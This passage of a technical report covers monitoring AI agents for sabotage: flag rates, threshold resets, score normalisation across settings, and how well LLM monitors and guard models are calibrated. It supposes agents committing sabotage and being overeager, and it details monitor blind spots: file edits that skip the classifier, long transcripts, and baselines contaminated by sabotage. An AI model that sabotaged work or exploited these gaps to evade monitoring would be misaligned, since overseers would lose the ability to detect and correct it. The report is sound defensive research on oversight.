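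The classifier changed between some of these tests, so the type of action doesn't explain all the differences. The August announcement gives no new false-positive rate for ordinary work, so it's unclear whether the lower miss rate came with more false alarms. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems, tested a later version of Claude Code and reported that file edits in the project folder still skip the classifier.

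None of these tests measures sabotage. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and said it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. A saboteur's actions might be easier to recognise than an overeager agent's, or much harder, and the table does not show which.

### Watching the flag rate

An operator can look for a shift from the baseline by tracking the share of runs the monitor flags, without knowing which runs are sabotage. If that share rises from 1% to 3.4%, the change is clear within 1,000 runs, because the monitor flags about 34 of them instead of about 10.

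The flag rate alone doesn't show whether benign scores have risen or sabotage has become more common. With the curves used above, it would rise to 3.4% if benign scores rose by half a standard deviation or if sabotage increased to 3.2% of all runs. The share of new runs scoring above the baseline median can help distinguish the two. That share would rise from 50% to 69% if all benign scores rose by half a standard deviation, but only to about 52% if sabotage increased to 3.2%. A hundred runs are usually enough to tell the difference, without reading any transcripts.

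If a new type of harmless task makes up 3% of the work and scores as high as sabotage, this check can't distinguish it from an increase in sabotage, because the flag rate and the median will look the same in either case. Someone then has to read the flagged runs to find out which it is.

The flag rate is nearly useless for noticing rare sabotage. If sabotage increases tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 runs to 1 in 1,000, the expected number of flags in 10,000 runs rises from about 101 to 107. Chance alone commonly changes that number by ten.

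A stable flag rate is also weak evidence that a monitor works well. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if the false-positive rate is 0.4% per action and errors are independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would contain a false alarm even if the agent never did anything wrong.

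Checking the flag rate every day with a test that gives a false warning 5% of the time will almost certainly produce a false warning eventually. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that allows continuous checking. It is designed to detect when a prediction model has started to make more large errors, before anyone knows the right answers.

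One method uses a second model to estimate the first model's errors. It sets a threshold on the estimates, using older cases with known answers, so that most cases above the threshold have large errors. It then tracks the share of new cases above the threshold and calculates a lower confidence limit for that share, which remains valid however often it is checked. The alarm goes off when this limit exceeds the upper limit for the old error rate plus a tolerance. The estimates can be quite poor, because only their rough order matters. In tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but usually at least three quarters of the cases above the threshold had large errors, even after the data shifted.

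The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases with small errors but high estimates don't become more common. Amoukou and colleagues argue that only a shift specific to those rare cases would violate this assumption by much, and they found only small violations in their data. The assumption is harder to accept for sabotage, where the equivalent cases are benign runs with high suspicion scores, because new work can easily produce more of them. An operator could still use the method to detect a rise in the flag rate, but couldn't conclude from it that sabotage had increased.

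The method also tracks the average since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to late changes. If the monitor has flagged 1% of the first 100,000 runs and then starts to flag 3.4%, the running average takes another 26,000 runs to reach 1.5%. An operator can shorten the delay by restarting the count periodically.

### Resetting the threshold on recent runs

The obvious response to a shift is to reset the threshold using recent runs from real work. If benign scores have risen by half a standard deviation, resetting raises the threshold by the same amount and restores the 1% false-positive rate. If sabotage scores haven't changed, it also lowers the detection rate from 75% to 57%. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same kind of loss when they reset MTK's threshold on real messages.

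Keeping the old threshold is sometimes better than raising it to restore the old false-positive rate. If one run in 1,000 is sabotage, keeping it produces about 24 more false alarms per 1,000 runs and catches 0.18 more cases of sabotage, or about 130 extra false alarms per extra case caught. At $100 per review, that is worthwhile if a missed case costs more than about $13,000.

Recent runs can also contain sabotage. Suppose the operator resets the threshold every month to flag the top 1% of the previous month's runs, without first removing sabotage from them. The table shows what happens in 10,000 runs if benign work stays the same but sabotage becomes more common and stays at the new rate.

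| Sabotage runs in 10,000 | Flags, old threshold | Sabotage caught, old threshold | Flags, after reset | Sabotage caught, after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7 or 8 | 100 | 7 |
| 100 | 174 | 75 | 100 | 63 |
| 200 | 248 | 150 | 100 | 91 |
| 500 | 470 | 375 | 100 | 99 |

The reset counts the sabotage as part of normal work. With 500 sabotage runs, the old threshold would have caught 375 of them, but the new one catches only 99, because it can't flag more than 100 runs in total. The flag rate is back at 1%, so an operator watching it would conclude that nothing is wrong. The loss in detection is small when sabotage is very rare and grows as sabotage becomes more common, which is when the operator most needs the warning.

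In the last row, almost every flagged run is sabotage, although a 1% false-positive rate should produce about 95 false alarms. Reviewers who find hardly any false alarms should suspect that the threshold is too high.

To fix contaminated baselines, Bashari and colleagues tested removing only confirmed outliers from the top scores. This also works for a reset. In the row with 200 sabotage runs, reviewers would have to read the top 250 or so transcripts and remove 150 cases of sabotage before the threshold returned to its correct level.

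Leaving out every run that the monitor flagged would avoid this work, but it makes the threshold too low, and each reset lowers it further. The first threshold flags 1% of benign runs. The next one also flags the top 1% of the remaining runs, so it flags about 2% of all benign runs, and the one after that flags about 3%. Even if neither the work nor the monitor changed, the false-positive rate would be about 12% after twelve monthly resets.

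It is safer to reset the threshold only for a known reason, such as a new type of task, and to keep the old threshold running alongside the new one for a while. The operator can then count the runs that only the old threshold flags and read some of them. If they are mostly harmless examples of the new task, the reset was probably right.

### Reading runs that the monitor didn't flag

Reviewers also need to read some unflagged runs, because flagged runs can't show how much sabotage the monitor misses. If they read 299 unflagged runs at random and find no sabotage, the operator can be 95% confident that sabotage makes up at most 1% of unflagged runs. A sample of this size is far too small to rule out sabotage at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but it can reveal that the threshold is letting a lot of sabotage through. In the last row of the table above, about 4% of unflagged runs are sabotage, so a random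 sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one. If 100 of all 10,000 runs are sabotage, the chance is 31%.

Reading runs just below the threshold is more efficient than reading unflagged runs at random. With the curves used here, 83% of the sabotage that the monitor misses scores above the 90th percentile of benign runs, in a band that contains only about 9% of unflagged runs. A transcript from this band is therefore about nine times as likely to be sabotage as a random unflagged one. But reviewers who read only this band would miss any new kind of sabotage that gets low scores, so some of the sample should come from the lowest-scoring runs too. When estimating the total, the operator has to weight each case to correct for the uneven sampling. If reviewers read one in ten runs from the band and one in a thousand from the rest, each case they find in the band counts as ten and each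 case from the rest counts as a thousand.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise sabotage when they read it. If they recognise only half of it, finding none in 299 transcripts supports a limit of 2%, not 1%. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were trying to finish a coding task, so an auditor looking for sabotage would presumably do better. Still, the decline is a reason to give each reviewer only a few transcripts and to slip in some known cases of sabotage to measure how many they catch.

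The sample should also include actions that the monitor never scored. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 51 of the 115 missed actions were file edits that skipped the classifier. Changing the threshold would not have caught them, and they would not have shown up in the flag rate.

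## Can scores from different tasks, agents or monitors be compared?

An operator who runs several agents on several kinds of task would like a single review list for all of them. For that list to work, a score of 60 has to mean the same on a documentation task as on a server task. A monitor can rank runs perfectly within each setting and still not meet this requirement.

### Two perfect rankings and a bad list

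Suppose a monitor scores 100 runs in each of two settings, and one run in each setting is sabotage. In setting A, where agents edit documentation, the benign runs score 5 to 20 and the sabotage run scores 40. In setting B, where agents administer servers, the benign runs score 50 to 70 and the sabotage run scores 85. The AUROC is 1 in both settings.

If the operator sorts all 200 runs by score, the sabotage in B comes first, followed by the 99 benign runs in B. The sabotage in A is in 101st place, so a reviewer reads every benign run in B before reaching it. Any single threshold low enough to catch the sabotage in A also flags all of B. Separate thresholds, such as 30 for A and 80 for B, would catch both cases with no false alarms.

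The AUROC of the pooled list is only 0.75, because the sabotage run in A outranks half of the 198 benign runs. Pooling can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose scores are random within each setting but always higher in B than in A, and testers take 90% of their sabotage runs from B and 90% of their benign runs from A. The pooled AUROC is then 0.90, although the monitor can't distinguish sabotage from benign work in either setting.

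### What moves the scores?

Even the range of scores that the prompt allows can change a model's ratings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had language models rate the same answers on thirteen numerical scales, changed nothing else in the prompt, and converted every rating to a 0–100 scale. When GPT-5-mini rated its own answers to hard user requests, the converted ratings averaged 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Across six sets of questions and the other twelve scales, 14.2% of converted ratings differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's rating with the 0–5 scale.

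Unusual ranges changed the ratings most. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the model's most common rating was 7.0, equivalent to 80 on a 0–100 scale, whereas on the 0–5 scale it usually gave a 5, equivalent to 100. Even switching between two ordinary scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, moved 24.2% of ratings by more than 10 points in a test of following instructions, compared with 5.0% in a maths test. Ratings generally moved more where quality was a matter of judgement than where answers were right or wrong. Rating suspicion is probably also a matter of judgement.

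On the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of maths ratings that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% when the model was told to give the top score to a fully correct or excellent answer. For the hard user requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that ratings also change with the order in which a prompt lists the grades and with the labels it gives them.

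How much scores shift with the rating scale also depends on the monitor model. When Kim and colleagues switched from the 0–5 scale to the 0.74–1.48 scale, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings moved by more than 10 points, compared with 88.0% of Gemma-3-4B's. Gemma still had an AUROC of 0.875 for telling right answers from wrong ones, so a model can rank answers fairly well even if its ratings change greatly with the scale.

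A task's subject matter affects its score because some harmless work looks more suspicious than other harmless work. An agent that administers servers deletes files, restarts services and reads passwords as part of its job, while an agent that edits documentation rarely has a reason to. This may be why the classifier that Ji and colleagues tested blocked permitted actions about four times as often on high-impact systems as on low-impact ones.

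### Long transcripts

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how a transcript's length affects its score. The researchers started with transcripts of a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's email to find out how much she owes her friends and then sends the payments. They lengthened these transcripts with harmless email and file searches, creating six groups that ranged from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. Each malicious transcript contained one of four violations, such as paying the wrong person or spending from a budget the user had ruled out. Its benign counterpart was identical except that it lacked the violation. Seven Claude models then rated the transcripts from 1 to 5.

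The main measure was the suspicion gap, the mean score of the malicious transcripts minus that of the benign ones. Past about 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors scored benign transcripts above malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero beyond 50,000 tokens. A separate threshold for long transcripts could correct for the change in the scale of the scores, but not for the monitor's failure to rank malicious transcripts above benign ones.

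The suspicion gap can fail to reflect a problem that affects all runs in a setting equally. In the two-setting example, if the average benign score is at the midpoint of the benign range, the gap is 27.5 in A and 25 in B, so the monitor looks about equally good in both, even though no single threshold works for both. Yang and colleagues preferred the gap to the AUROC because the gap is more sensitive to changes in the level of scores, but neither measure changes when benign and malicious scores rise by the same amount. An operator has to check the average benign score to notice such a rise.

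Yang and colleagues also tested a fix in which one model reads the whole transcript under neutral instructions and lists the relevant facts, and a second model gives a score based only on that list. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most violations even beyond 50,000 tokens. The weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations. The neutral instructions also prevented refusals, which leave the operator with no score. But the list was sometimes so neutral that the scoring model failed to detect how bad the behaviour was.

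It is unclear how much of the improvement came from giving the scoring model less to read. Yang and colleagues wrote separate fact-finding instructions for each of the four violations, while the standard monitor had only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour. In a test on leaked personal data in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026), naming what to check was enough alone to raise the monitors' average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. An operator who doesn't know what form sabotage will take can't give such specific instructions and might gain less. The added searches also made up more than half of the longest transcripts for three of the four violations, so irrelevant material may have confused the monitors as much as length did.

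### One threshold, many false-positive rates

A single threshold for all settings usually gives each setting a different false-positive rate. Suppose it flags 0.2% of benign documentation runs and 4.2% of benign server runs. If documentation makes up 80% of benign runs and server work the other 20%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 4.2% = 1.0%. If the split later becomes even, the overall rate rises to 2.2%, although scores within each setting have not changed.

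Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) described this problem in image recognition in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They studied detectors that flag images unlike anything a classifier has learned to recognise, so a false positive is a flag on a familiar image. They compared a single threshold, set to flag 5% of all familiar images, with separate thresholds for each class, each set to flag 5% of the familiar images in that class. The table shows the lowest and highest false-positive rates among the classes for one detector.

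| Images | Classes | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 5.0% to 5.1% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 5.0% to 6.7% |
| ImageNet (many kinds of objects) | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 5.1% to 10.0% |

When Guarrera and colleagues changed the mix of classes in CIFAR-10, the overall rate moved by about a percentage point with one threshold and stayed near 5% with separate thresholds. With separate thresholds, the detector missed somewhat more unfamiliar images, 42% instead of 39% with CIFAR-10 and 65% instead of 57% with ImageNet.

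The last column is probably too optimistic. The CIFAR-10 rates differ between classes by only about 0.03 percentage points. On new images, chance alone would make them differ by about 0.3 points, even with 6,000 images per class. So Guarrera and colleagues probably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds.

### Putting settings on a common scale

An operator can set a separate threshold for each setting by taking the same quantile of its benign scores, as METR did for each pair of agent and monitor. If each threshold is the highest benign score, the operator needs 299 benign runs per setting to be 95% confident that the setting's false-positive rate is at most 1%, or 5,980 runs for twenty settings. With that many runs, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty settings has a rate above 1%. To be 95% confident about all twenty together, the operator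 needs about 600 runs per setting, or 12,000 in total. Settings with few runs may have to share a threshold with similar ones.

Separate thresholds flag runs but don't rank the flagged runs from different settings. To rank them, the operator can replace each score with its percentile among benign runs from the same setting. In the two-setting example, both sabotage runs score above every benign run in their settings, so they take the top two places in the pooled list.

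Percentiles need the same kind of data as thresholds, preferably with baseline sets of similar size. If one setting has 20 baseline runs and another has 999, the lowest possible p-values are 4.8% and 0.1%, so even the most blatant sabotage in the first setting will rank below about 47 of every 1,000 benign runs in the second.

Researchers in speaker verification have long worked on a similar problem. Their software scores how well a recording matches a stored model of the person the speaker claims to be, and some stored models give high scores to almost everyone. Bimbot, Bonastre and colleagues (2004), in *A Tutorial on Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, give the usual correction,

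z = (s − μ) / σ,

where s is the original score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that impostors get.

The two main versions differ in how they obtain μ and σ. Z-norm scores a collection of impostors' recordings against the claimed person's model, which the software can do in advance. *Score Normalization for Text-Independent Speaker Verification Systems* (Auckenthaler, Carey and Lloyd-Thomas, 2000) introduced T-norm, which scores the new recording against the models of many other people. T-norm corrects for recordings that match everyone unusually well or badly, but the software has to repeat the extra scoring for each new recording.

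A monitor's equivalent of Z-norm uses the mean and standard deviation of benign scores in each setting. If benign scores are spread evenly over their ranges in the two-setting example, the results are:

| Run | Original score | After Z-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in A | 40 | 6.4 |
| Sabotage in B | 85 | 4.3 |
| Highest benign run in A | 20 | 1.7 |
| Highest benign run in B | 70 | 1.7 |

Both sabotage runs now score highest, and any threshold between 1.7 and 4.3 separates them from the benign runs. The correction needs no sabotage runs, which is useful because confirmed sabotage is scarce. Bimbot and colleagues note a similar shortage in speaker verification, which relies on impostors' scores partly because recordings of the genuine speaker are hard to get.

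Z-norm can work with smaller baseline sets because it estimates only a mean and a standard deviation for each setting. With 50 benign runs and normally distributed scores, a threshold intended to flag 1% of benign runs will usually flag between about 0.2% and 3.7%. This is imprecise, but 50 runs are too few to set a 1% threshold by quantile.

Comparing scores by how many standard deviations they are above the benign mean assumes that the distribution of benign scores has the same shape in every setting. Suppose 97% of benign runs in one setting score 10 and the other 3% score 90. The mean is 12.4 and the standard deviation is 13.6, so a score of 90 becomes 5.7. In a setting with normally distributed benign scores, fewer than one benign run in 100 million would reach 5.7. Percentiles avoid this problem because they would show that 3% of benign runs in the first setting score 90.

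T-norm is harder to adapt. The operator could ask the monitor several reference questions about the same transcript, such as whether it shows faults known to be absent, and compare the suspicion score with those answers. If long transcripts raise the monitor's scores on every question, this might correct for it. The idea is speculative, and every extra question takes more compute. But because the correction differs from run to run, it could also improve the ranking of runs within a setting, which Z-norm can't do.

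Bimbot and colleagues also describe separate corrections for different types of telephone handset. When the handset is unknown, the software groups similar recordings and corrects each group separately. An operator could likewise group transcripts by length or content. *Pushing the Frontiers of Self-Distillation Prototypes Network with Dimension Regularization* (2025) describes a later method that averages the two kinds of correction and uses only the comparison speakers with the highest scores.

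### Equal percentiles, unequal probabilities

Even after any of these corrections, equal scores can mean very different probabilities of sabotage. In the earlier million-run example, where one run in 10,000 was sabotage, only 0.8% of flagged runs were sabotage. In a riskier setting where one run in 100 is sabotage, 45% of flagged runs would be sabotage, with the same false-positive rate of 1% and detection rate of 80%. A run just above the 99th benign percentile therefore deserves more attention in the riskier setting.

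The operator could try to equalise precision instead. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that shows what this would require. With false-positive rate f, base rate π, precision r and detection rate d,

f = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − r) / r] × d.

To reach 50% precision with an 80% detection rate, a monitor needs a false-positive rate of 0.81% in the riskier setting and 0.008% in the safer one, about 100 times lower. With a 1% false-positive rate, reaching 50% precision in the safer setting would require a detection rate of almost 10,000%, which is impossible. When base rates differ, a monitor can't have the same precision, false-positive rate and detection rate in both settings unless it catches no sabotage or raises no false alarms.

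Chouldechova examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are compatible. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and detection rates are the same for both groups, the identity implies a false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

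Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a monitor's scores are calibrated in two settings with different base rates of sabotage, and its predictions are imperfect, then the average score of benign runs, sabotage runs or both must differ between the settings.

The proof is short. Calibrated probabilities add up to the number of sabotage runs, so their average is the base rate π. If benign runs average x and sabotage runs average y, then

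(1 − π)x + πy = π, so x = [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − y).

Suppose a calibrated monitor gives sabotage runs an average score of 0.6 in two settings, with sabotage base rates of 10% and 1%. Benign runs must then average 0.044 in the first setting and 0.004 in the second. With the same sabotage average in both settings, the benign averages can be equal only if the monitor is perfect, scoring every sabotage run 1 and every benign run 0.

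The operator therefore has to choose between minimising total losses and spreading interruptions evenly among teams. Applying the cost rule to calibrated probabilities minimises losses, but it will usually flag a larger share of benign runs in the riskier setting. Setting a separate threshold for each setting, chosen to give the same false-positive rate, spreads interruptions more evenly. Unequal false-positive rates are easier to defend for agents than for defendants, since a false alarm usually takes some review time rather than someone's freedom. But the people who depend on the riskier setting will still have their work interrupted more often.

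Very low base rates make the conflict look smaller than it is. With base rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, and sabotage runs again averaging 0.6, the benign averages differ by less than 0.04 percentage points, but one is still ten times the other. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which base rates this close can count as approximately equal. But when nearly all runs are benign, a tenfold difference in false-positive rates would determine most of the review workload.

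### Is one agent more suspicious than another?

The same problems arise when one agent is judged more suspicious than another because its mean score is higher. Suppose agents X and Y never commit sabotage and get the same scores on the same tasks, averaging 12.5 in setting A and 60 in setting B. If X does 80% of its work in B and Y does only 20% of its work there, X averages 50.5 and Y averages 22. Even if X scored five points lower than Y on every task, its mean would still be more than twice Y's.

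If the scores were calibrated probabilities for each agent, comparing means would be valid, because each mean would equal that agent's rate of sabotage. But a mean of raw scores mostly reflects benign work. In setting A, the sabotage run scores 27.5 points above the benign average, so sabotage in one run per 1,000 would raise an agent's mean by about 0.03 points. Sabotage would have to make up 18% of one agent's runs to explain a five-point difference between two agents. A much more likely explanation is that one agent writes longer transcripts or runs more commands.

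Giving both agents the same tasks, monitor and prompt removes the effect of different work on their scores, but not the effect of different habits. Ranking each run as a percentile of the same agent's benign runs removes the effect of habits too. But each agent's benign runs then average about the 50th percentile by construction, so the operator can't use that average to compare the agents. If one agent's baseline set contains a lot of unnoticed sabotage, this method will also treat that sabotage as normal.

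To find out which agent commits more sabotage, reviewers have to read runs from both and count confirmed cases. They should include unflagged runs, because the monitor may be better at catching one agent than the other. If it catches 80% of agent X's sabotage and 40% of agent Y's, equal numbers of confirmed cases among the flagged runs would mean Y committed twice as much.

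## Do language-model monitors give accurate probabilities when asked?

If a monitor's stated probabilities were accurate, an operator could compare them across settings and weigh them against the cost of a review. Researchers have tested the probabilities that models state mainly on harmful text and factual questions. The models were usually overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their stated probabilities implied, but the size of the error varied greatly with the model, the task and the form of the answer.

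### How to measure calibration

Researchers check a model's calibration on cases with known answers. They group the cases by stated probability and compare each group's average stated probability with how often the event happened. A reliability diagram plots the two against each other. If the probabilities are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports such a comparison for a language model that read 490 pairs of answers and stated the probability that answer A was better than B.

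| Stated probability | Average in the group | How often A was better |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17% | 12% |
| 20–40% | 29% | 41% |
| 40–60% | 43% | 53% |
| 60–80% | 69% | 46% |
| 80–100% | 88% | 76% |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. Suppose there are n cases in M groups, and group m has nₘ cases, an average stated probability of pₘ and an actual frequency of sₘ. Then

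ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |sₘ − pₘ|,

where the sum runs over all M groups. Because large groups count more, a low ECE can hide large errors among the few highest scores. If 90% of runs are in groups with a gap of 1 percentage point and the other 10% are in a group with a gap of 30 points, the ECE is only 3.9%.

Most studies of language models calculate expected calibration error (ECE) for the model's confidence in its verdict, which can hide errors in the probability of sabotage. Suppose a monitor gives 100 runs a 90% probability of sabotage, and 80 of them are sabotage. It gives another 100 runs a 10% probability, and none of them are sabotage. The monitor is 90% confident in all 200 verdicts, and 180 of them are correct, so the ECE of its confidence is zero even though both of its probabilities of sabotage are 10 percentage points too high.

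The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and it can be computed without grouping predictions. It also improves with better ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The *Probability calibration* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, notes that a model with a lower Brier score may be worse calibrated but better at telling the classes apart.

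### The monitor that always answers 0

When sabotage is very rare, a useless monitor can do very well on both ECE and the Brier score. In the earlier example, 100 of the million runs are sabotage. If a monitor gives every run a probability of 0, all runs fall into one group with an average predicted probability of 0 and an actual sabotage rate of 0.01%. The ECE is therefore 0.01%, and the Brier score is 0.0001.

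The table compares this monitor with one that flags 80 of the 100 sabotage runs and 9,999 benign runs, so a flagged run has a 0.8% chance of being sabotage. In the second row, the second monitor gives flagged runs a probability of 2%, and in the third row it gives them the correct 0.8%. In both rows, it gives unflagged runs the correct probability.

| Monitor | ECE (millionths) | Brier score (millionths) |
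|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | 100 | 100.0 |
| Catches 80%, gives flagged runs 2% | 122 | 100.8 |
| Catches 80%, gives flagged runs 0.8% | 0 | 99.4 |

The monitor that never catches anything scores better on both measures than the one that catches 80% of sabotage but overstates its probabilities. Even perfect calibration improves the Brier score by less than 1%. A monitor that gave every run the base rate, 0.01%, would have an ECE of zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both point out this weakness of ECE.

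An operator can avoid this problem by checking calibration near the probabilities where decisions change, and by comparing predicted and observed rates as ratios. The 2% in the second row is 2.5 times too high, but this error adds little to the ECE. Testing on a set where half the runs are sabotage also makes it easy to spot a monitor that always answers 0, because its ECE there is 50%. But errors measured on a balanced test can be very different from those in real work.

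### Guard models

Guard models screen chatbot conversations for harmful content. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. The models classified users' prompts or chatbots' responses as safe or unsafe, and the researchers calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities of the two answer tokens. The table shows results for four of the models.

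| Guard model | Average ECE, prompts | Range across datasets | Average ECE, responses | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% to 68.1% | 22.7% | 14.2% to 29.1% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 7.6% to 33.4% | 24.0% | 11.1% to 32.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% to 33.8% | 18.8% | 12.8% to 23.3% |
| MD-Judge | not tested | | 11.4% | 7.7% to 17.7% |

WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error of all the models for prompts, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses. Liu and colleagues consider any error above 10% poor. In the confidence distributions they examined most closely, three of four models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

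Guard models that classified well could still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the response. HarmBench-Mistral, another guard model, had an ECE of 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on those from Solar. An agent monitor may have the same problem, so operators should recheck its calibration for each new agent.

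Newer guard models can still be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its tests, had a high expected calibration error (ECE) and was often wrong with more than 90% confidence. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75%.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven datasets. Excluding data known to overlap with the guard models' training, average ECE was 13% for the guard models and 20.5% for the general-purpose models. The next table shows four of the general-purpose models. The first three columns of figures use token probabilities, and the last uses the confidence each model stated on a scale from 1 to 10.

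| Model | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful items | ECE, benign items | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 10.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% | 8.8% |

Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, usually with high confidence, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. If nearly all items were benign, as is presumably true of agent runs, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) would rise towards 73% and OLMo's would fall towards 6%. OLMo's low ECE would largely reflect its tendency to call items safe, so it would be a poor reason to choose OLMo as a monitor.

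Small changes to the prompt also sometimes changed whether a model mostly flagged too much or too little. Hu tested four models on three datasets. Rewording the instructions changed the direction of the error in one of the 12 model-dataset combinations. Swapping the letters A and B, which stood for "flag" and "do not flag", changed it in four, all with Gemma or OLMo.

### Judges and stated confidence

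Language models that judge other models' answers are also overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one correct and the other subtly wrong. For each pair, the judges chose an answer and stated their confidence.

| Judge | Correct | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8% |
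| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% |

If a judge is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Qwen3 and GPT-4o were both about 89% confident on average, although one was right far more often. Much of the difference in calibration between these judges may therefore come from their accuracy rather than from how cautiously they stated their confidence. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably counted some inconsistent or unusable answers as errors.

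Difficulty has a similar effect within a single model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, with a preregistered analysis plan. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current minimum age, and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the correct age. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the stated probability averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The models stated higher probabilities when the margin was wider, but the increase was too small.

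Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the lifespan test, their average ECE was 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the other six. The correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. These results are encouraging for monitoring, since newer models generally reason before they answer. But the test gave the models unusually clear information about how hard each question was, which transcripts rarely provide.

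Stated probabilities also cluster at round numbers. On the lifespan questions, 91.4% of the probabilities from non-reasoning models were multiples of 5%, including all of GPT-4o's. The average for reasoning models was 61.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rounded least, at 18.0%, about the share expected if it had no preference among whole percentages. Steps of 5% are far too coarse for decisions about rare sabotage.

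Some models hardly vary their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Asking for a number can make overconfidence worse. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model faced questions it had no way to answer with certainty. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a number.

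### Stated numbers or token probabilities?

Token probabilities don't bunch at round numbers, but they are often too extreme. In the study of 490 pairs, most of the judge's token probabilities were below 20% or above 80%. In the group where they averaged 3% for answer A, A was better 31% of the time. The average gap across groups between the judge's probabilities and how often A was better was 27 percentage points for token probabilities and 12 for stated ones. Hu likewise found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six general-purpose models.

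*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. Gemma-3-4B was right 15.7% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 78.3% for stated confidence and 49.7% for token probabilities. Rewording the request to ask for a percentage didn't remove the overconfidence in any model. Some models also gave answers that the software couldn't read as a number.

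Question difficulty may explain the disagreement. The gap was largest on questions the model usually got wrong, where it spread its probability over many possible tokens but still stated high confidence. The models in Hu's study chose between two options and were usually right. A monitor's verdict also has two options, so Hu's result is probably the better guide, but difficult transcripts could produce the larger errors.

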